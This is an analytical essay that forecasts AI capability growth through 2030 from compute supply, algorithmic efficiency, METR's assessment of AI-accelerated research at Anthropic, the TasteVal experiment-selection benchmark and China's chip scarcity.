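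### Capability and effective compute

A developer can improve a model by spending more compute or by using compute better. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the operations, the developer gains as much as it would from twice as many chips. Forecasters therefore multiply training compute *C* by algorithmic efficiency *A* to get effective compute. In the usual model, capability rises with its logarithm:

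**capability = *a* + *b* × log(*C* × *A*)**

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the test. Every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so a forecaster can estimate the gains from hardware and from better methods separately, then add them.

Many forecasters measure AI capability by time horizon, a metric from the Berkeley nonprofit METR. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate that the time horizon grows in proportion to effective compute raised to the power 0.454. A tenfold increase in effective compute would therefore lengthen a two-hour horizon to 5.7 hours.

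If compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, a tenfold increase takes ln 10 / ln *g* years. The last column of the next table also includes gains from better methods, using Whitfill and colleagues' central estimate of 3.5 times a year.

| Growth of compute | Time for 10 times the compute | Time for 10 times the effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times a year (largest training runs since 2020) | 1.4 years | 0.8 years |
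| 3.3 times a year (chip sales since 2022) | 1.9 years | 0.9 years |
| 2.5 times a year (chip sales since 2024) | 2.5 years | 1.1 years |

If growth in compute slows from 3.3 to 2.5 times a year, the next tenfold increase in compute comes seven months later, but the next tenfold increase in effective compute, which also counts gains from better methods, comes only about six weeks later. The six-week figure assumes that methods keep improving at the same rate when chips are scarcer.

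### How long leading labs can outgrow the world

The leading labs can go on adding compute faster than the world does only until they run out of other people's chips:

**years until a lab needs the whole stock = ln(1 / its share) / ln(its growth / the stock's growth)**

A lab that starts with 20% of the world's stock and quadruples its use each year, while the stock grows 2.5-fold, would need all of it after ln 5 / ln 1.6 = 3.4 years. The next table replaces the 20% with shares based on Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025. The ranges reflect uncertainty over whether 12 million or 16 million H100e were running then.

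| Who grows 4 times a year | Share at the end of 2025 | Stock grows 2.5 times a year | Stock grows 3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI alone | 11–15% | 4.1–4.7 years | 6.7–7.7 years |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 18–24% | 3.0–3.6 years | 4.9–5.9 years |
| The five largest labs | 38–51% | 1.4–2.0 years | 2.3–3.3 years |

The stock tripled in 2025, but its growth should slow toward the 2.5-fold growth of chip sales. The actual values therefore probably lie between the last two columns, and closer to the first of those two as time passes.

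The labs' share of chips would stop growing well before it reached 100%, because other users need chips too. If OpenAI and Anthropic could never get more than half of a chip stock growing 2.5-fold a year, they would reach that limit between mid-2027 and early 2028.

Their plans are consistent with growth near 4 times a year until then. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI expects to go from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to a "low double-digit" number in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power capacity would grow 2.5 times a year. Chips do about 1.4 times as much arithmetic per watt each year, so its computing power would grow about 3.5 times a year.

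After that, the labs could keep increasing their compute fourfold a year only if the whole industry's compute grew as fast. Performance per dollar rises about 45% a year, so industry spending would have to grow 2.8-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $7.6 trillion in 2029, about 7% of today's gross world product. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. It doesn't expect progress to stop when the labs reach the ceiling, since even flat spending would add chips.

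A lab can also make its largest training run grow faster than its fleet for several years if it is willing to take chips from experiments and customers. At the per-chip speed DeepSeek achieved, a million H100e do about 10²⁸ FLOP in nine months. At that speed, OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could do about 2.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year, and a training run the size of Grok 4's would use about 2% of that.

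### Do better methods need more chips?

Researchers find better methods by trying many ideas and keeping the few that work, and each trial uses chips. If the number of trials limits progress, scarce hardware slows growth in both *C* and *A*. But if AI systems become good enough at choosing trials, or at predicting results without running them, methods could keep improving on a fixed stock of chips. In the extreme case, called a "software-only singularity", AI improves its own software faster and faster with no new hardware.

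Whitfill, of MIT, Snodin, an independent researcher, and Becker, of METR, worked out what follows if experiments are the limit. They borrowed a standard equation from the economics of innovation, where *E* is the compute used for experiments:

**d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ***

A positive *β* means that each further improvement is harder to find than the last, and *λ* measures how much extra experiments help. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of *A*, which is proportional to *E*^*λ* / *A*^*β*. That rate can stay constant only if *A*^*β* grows as fast as *E*^*λ*, so in the long run the logarithm of *A* grows *λ*/*β* times as fast as the logarithm of *E*. An earlier estimate for OpenAI put that ratio at about 0.95, in which case methods would improve almost as fast as the compute available for testing them grows.

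If training and experiments also take constant shares of a lab's compute, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon doubled every seven months. With an exponent of 0.454, that pace requires effective compute to grow roughly 14-fold a year, which is about 3.9-fold from compute multiplied by 3.5-fold from better methods. If compute growth then slows to 2.5-fold a year, the doubling time rises to about 10.4 months if progress in methods depends on experiments, but only to about 8.4 months if it doesn't.

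Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of this, the claim that the time horizon rises steadily with compute when methods stay the same. They used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, which each contain models of several sizes trained in nearly the same way. On logarithmic axes, a single slope for all 30 data points explained 91% of the variation within each group, and 95% after an adjustment for models that had too little data for their size. The test is reasonable but limited, because the points come from only two families, most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, and the line flattens somewhat for the largest models. The estimate that methods improve 3.5-fold a year is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.9-fold to 37-fold.

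They then applied the model to OpenAI's projections, in which compute grows at the old rate until about 2028 and then slows. Under those projections, the model forecasts agents that complete one-month tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. Agents that complete them 80% of the time are delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens during the slowdown. When the researchers allowed returns to flatten, as results from the largest models hinted they might, the delay for one-week tasks grew from two years to seven.

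The model leaves out research labor, so it can't produce a software-only singularity. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers, giving labor about two-thirds of the weight and compute one-third. Halving the growth of compute then cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because they assume OpenAI's staff grows only 1.6-fold a year. By the same formula, a drop in compute growth from 3.9-fold to 2.5-fold a year would not slow the growth of the time horizon if effective research labor grew 4-fold a year. No lab can hire that fast, but AI agents might supply the rest of the labor.

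Progress has already outpaced the trend that the slowdown forecast started from. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that the horizons of newer models double about every 3.5 months. With the same exponent, this would require effective compute to grow nearly 200-fold a year, far faster than chip sales or any estimate of training compute has grown. Either methods improved much faster than before, perhaps because reinforcement learning suits this kind of task, or METR's choice of tasks makes recent models look better than they are. The forecast's dates are therefore probably too late, although a drop in compute growth could still cause delays.

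### Anthropic's pace in 2026

The best evidence from inside a lab is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which METR's staff spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to the main findings, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, progress was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

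METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused this. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it attributed around 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but stressed that this share is uncertain. Some outsiders had suspected a one-off jump in scale. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, guessed that the model took about 10²⁷ FLOP to train and that its lead might fade if it was just larger than Anthropic's usual models. METR's judgment deserves more weight on this point because it had seen the training figures.

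Whitfill and colleagues' numbers roughly imply that compute and methods each supplied half of the earlier progress. If the total rate of progress has since doubled, as METR estimates, and the part from compute has stayed the same, the part from methods must have tripled. Over METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times for the total, methods would have sped up by between 1.6 and 5 times.

Other estimates of AI's help to researchers make a doubling plausible but don't prove it. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that output per researcher had therefore more than doubled, if the code is as good and as concise as before, though some of his colleagues disagree. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian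 Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR considered those polls very weak evidence.

Progress speeds up by less than researchers' productivity does, because researchers still have to wait for experiments. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that if staff worked four times as fast, progress would be only 1.75 times as fast. If the same relationship holds for larger gains, staff would need to work about 5.6 times as fast to double the pace of progress. That is well above Kwa's minimum and well below what the staff reported.

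Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this, arguing that the details would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Infobae says the figure could be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

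The assessment also can't show what would happen in a hardware shortage, because Anthropic's research didn't face one. The company's spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. METR saw no sign that compute, data or algorithms would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the work and has little confidence in that conclusion.

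### TasteVal: getting more from each experiment

Finding out whether AI can replace experiments requires measuring how well it chooses them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight open-ended research tasks, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The AI under test designed experiments and interpreted the results but wrote no code. A second AI, the same one in every run, carried out the experiments on a single H100 with a 40-hour computing limit. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who worked under the same limits and without AI help in designing experiments.

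The compute multiplier compares how much compute a model and the best expert needed to reach the same score. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model's multiplier was 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025 the best models' multiplier has doubled every three months, compared with every 14 months before that.

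A multiplier of 2.3 is as useful to a lab as having 2.3 times as many chips for experiments, an increase that takes about 11 months when hardware grows 2.5-fold a year. If the multiplier kept doubling every three months, it would grow 16-fold a year and far outweigh any plausible change in chip supply.

There are good reasons to doubt that this would carry over to a leading lab:

- The final results improved much more slowly. The score that models reached within the full 40 hours, relative to the experts, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. The models are learning to get good results sooner more than they are learning to get better ones.
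- Frontier research lacks clean scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by half or more, although with four tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant.
- None of the 540 submissions they classified contained a newly invented component. The models tuned and combined known methods. Human experts did the same here, but over a longer period somebody has to supply the new ideas.
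- Each run used one chip, and the experiments ran one after another. A lab runs thousands at once on far larger models.

In a smaller test in the same study, Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments. It then got about 1.38 times as much out of each hour of computing, at 53% higher total cost. The uncertainty interval for that multiplier is 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. If the effect is real, a lab short of chips could do the same research with fewer experiments by having the model think more. But the thinking also uses chips, so the lab would save much less hardware than the multiplier suggests.

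As an illustration, Jaffe and Sherburn fed their trend into an existing forecasting model, which moved the median date for AI that far surpasses humans from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that the gains carry over in full.

### China as a test of scarcity

China is the closest thing to an experiment on what happens when capable developers can't buy enough chips. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it began requiring licenses for Nvidia's cut-down H20. It lifted that restriction in July, but China then limited H20 imports.

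Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, compared with 72% in the United States. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e (90% interval 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. That total was therefore about 2 million H100e, not much more than OpenAI alone was using.

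The smuggling estimate combines two methods. The first counts chips that indictments and news investigations allege went missing on the way to other countries, then scales the count up for undetected cases, which gives about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by what each sells, which gives about 700,000. The alleged cases alone add up to nearly 300,000, mostly from two cases, one involving Supermicro employees and the other the Singaporean company Megaspeed. The total depends mainly on the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI guesses is about a quarter but could be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

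Chinese-made chips fill little of the gap. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100e, 7% as many as Colossus 2 had when Epoch AI made the comparison. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts its cost at $6.4 billion and its IT power at 170 megawatts. That is about $79,000 and 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, each roughly two and a half times the figure for SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. Horinger would fall further behind by early 2028, when Epoch AI expects it to have 141,000 H100e, about 4% of the 3.7 million that Meta's Hyperion site should have by then.

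Epoch AI also expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Nvidia's lead in usable HBM should shrink from 73-fold to 11-fold over those two years, but Epoch AI expects Nvidia to get nine times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte in 2028, up from nearly three times. Chinese developers also prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them, because the software for domestic ones is buggy and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

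The scarcity could ease quickly if the United States allowed more chip sales to China. A January 2026 rule permits sales of Nvidia's H200 case by case, and IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that up to one million chips could go to China under it. That would add about half as much computing power as China had at the end of 2025. Three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029, according to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

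### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek's V3 model convinced many people that scarcity hardly matters, but its reported training cost of $5.6 million is a small part of what a developer needs to start. In its technical report of December 2024, the company calculated that figure by multiplying the 2.79 million chip-hours of the final run, on 2,048 H800s, by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and stated that it excluded earlier research and trial runs. At the price of an H100, 2,048 chips cost about $53 million, before the network and the buildings.

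The cost of DeepSeek-V3's final training run should be compared with that of another model's final run, priced at a similar chip rental rate, such as the $400 million estimated for GPT-4.5. If V3's final run took the same share of DeepSeek's spending as GPT-4.5's took of OpenAI's training and research budget (8% to 24%), the full cost was between $23 million and $70 million.

V3 was still a real achievement. At the speed DeepSeek reported, the run took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, around a tenth of what Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model, and DeepSeek reported better scores on most tests. If training methods improved 3.5-fold a year, they would have cut the compute needed by a factor of only 1.7 in the five months between the two releases. Some of the extra saving came from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which Meta had avoided to keep training stable. DeepSeek showed that a skilled team can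 cheaply reach a level others have already reached, but the leading labs' growing budgets suggest that going beyond it costs a lot.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model on its index of hacking skills, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. If effective compute grows 14-fold a year, that lag corresponds to about a fourfold disadvantage in effective compute. At Anthropic's recent pace, which is twice as fast, the disadvantage is about 17-fold. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. That ratio falls between the two estimates, so this rough check is consistent with the basic model.

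China's lag is a poor guide to the effects of a worldwide shortage. Chinese developers learn from methods that better-equipped labs have already tested, and if every lab were short of chips there would be less to copy. Some of them rent chips in other countries, which US rules generally allow. The comparison also leaves out unreleased models, and The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026. China's experience suggests that scarcity delays a follower by months rather than years, but it would probably delay the leaders more.

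### Epoch AI's 2024 forecast, two years on

In August 2024 Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* asked whether training runs could keep growing 4 times a year until the end of the decade. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible by 2030, about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's. The study looked at power, chips, data and the delays inside a cluster, and expected power to run short first, then chips. Most of its assumptions now look cautious:

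| Assumption in 2024 | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The largest runs grow 4 times a year | About 5 times a year since 2020 |
| Single campuses reach 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030 | Two sites already have over 1 gigawatt of IT power |
| Chips do 4 times as much arithmetic per watt by 2030 | Rubin sites need about 0.5 kilowatts per H100e; the study allowed 1.7 for an H100 |
| US data centers have about 30 gigawatts for AI by 2030 | The chips Nvidia sold worldwide in one quarter need about 6 gigawatts |
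| Power runs short before chips | True for much of 2024 and 2025; chips have been scarcer since early 2026 |
| Developers might invest hundreds of billions of dollars | Spending is close to $1 trillion a year |

The study estimated that 100 million H100e could be available for one training run, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the industry will have sold about 750 million H100e by the end of 2029. One developer would need about 13% of them to reach 100 million, roughly OpenAI's share now. The sales projection depends on three more years of growth that nobody has yet paid for.

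A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need less than that, about 20 million H100e for nine months at DeepSeek's speed per chip. Going from Colossus 2 today to Hyperion in early 2028 means the largest site grows about 2.2 times a year. At that rate, the largest site would have 17 million H100e in early 2030, slightly too few for the run, but two campuses would be enough. The required growth in training compute also looks achievable. If Claude Mythos did use 10²⁷ FLOP in the spring of 2026, the largest run would have to grow 3.1 times a year to reach 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030.

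The study's data estimate is the part that events have tested least. The low end of its range for the largest run the available data could support was 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, below the headline figure. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that natural text will run out around the time spending stops growing, and that training compute will then grow three to four times more slowly than now. Reinforcement learning needs little new text, but its gains may not spread far beyond tasks developers can grade.

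Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 follow-up, again found continued growth feasible. It listed investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of research as the most credible reasons for a break from this trend. Only the last of these could speed up progress.

### Mistakes in going from chips to capability

- Applying the world's growth rate to a leading lab, or a lab's to the world. The difference between 4 and 2.5 times a year compounds to a factor of 4 in three years.
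- Treating a one-time gain as a growth rate. A lab that gets 2.3 times as much from its experiments gains that factor once, unless the multiplier keeps rising.
- Counting a gain twice. H100e already assumes 8-bit arithmetic, so a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit training belongs in either the hardware growth or the methods growth.
- Applying Anthropic's speed-up to every developer. METR measured one company, which had unusual access to strong internal models and a fast-growing budget.
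- Combining the faster time horizons with METR's doubling at Anthropic. The horizons sped up compared with 2019–2025 and Anthropic compared with 2024–2025, on different tests, so the two figures can't be multiplied.

### A forecast to 2030

The leading labs will probably keep increasing their compute by 3 to 4 times a year through 2027, then slow toward the growth rate of world supply. A fair range for supply growth from 2027 seems to be 1.8 to 2.5 times a year. The low end is based on spending growing 25% a year and performance per dollar 45%. Total sales by the end of 2028 would be about 200 million H100e at the low end and about 300 million at the high end. If spending fell, the total would be below this range.

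The largest training run finished by the end of 2030 would then use between 2 × 10²⁸ and 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, with a central estimate of about 10²⁹. To reach the top of that range, labs would have to keep increasing their computing capacity faster than the world as a whole, or use a larger share of their chips for one run.

The range for capability is wider. The next table gives yearly growth factors for the leading labs under different assumptions.

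| Case | Compute | Methods | Effective compute | Time for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply slows, and methods slow with it | 1.8 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 2 years |
| Supply holds, and methods depend on experiments | 2.5 | 2.4 | 6 | 1.3 years |
| Supply holds, and methods keep their old pace | 2.5 | 3.5 | 9 | 1.1 years |
| Labs keep outgrowing the world | 4 | 3.5 | 14 | 10 months |
| Supply holds, and AI triples the pace of methods | 2.5 | 43 | 107 | 6 months |

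In 2027 and 2028, effective compute seems most likely to grow tenfold every 6 to 12 months. The labs' compute can still grow faster than the world's supply, and the evidence from Anthropic is strong enough to take into account, even though the details are secret. From 2029 the range widens to between six months and two years per tenfold increase, because by then the labs will probably no longer be able to outpace the world's supply.

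The forecast depends most on how far AI can replace experiments on scarce chips. If compute grows 2.5 times a year, a tenfold increase in compute and methods combined takes between six and about 16 months, depending on the assumptions about methods. If methods improve 3.5 times a year, raising the growth of compute from 1.8 to 3.3 times a year shortens that time only from 15 months to 11. A better chip count would therefore narrow the forecast less than a repeat of METR's assessment at a lab short of research compute, or a version of TasteVal with larger experiments and no clean score.
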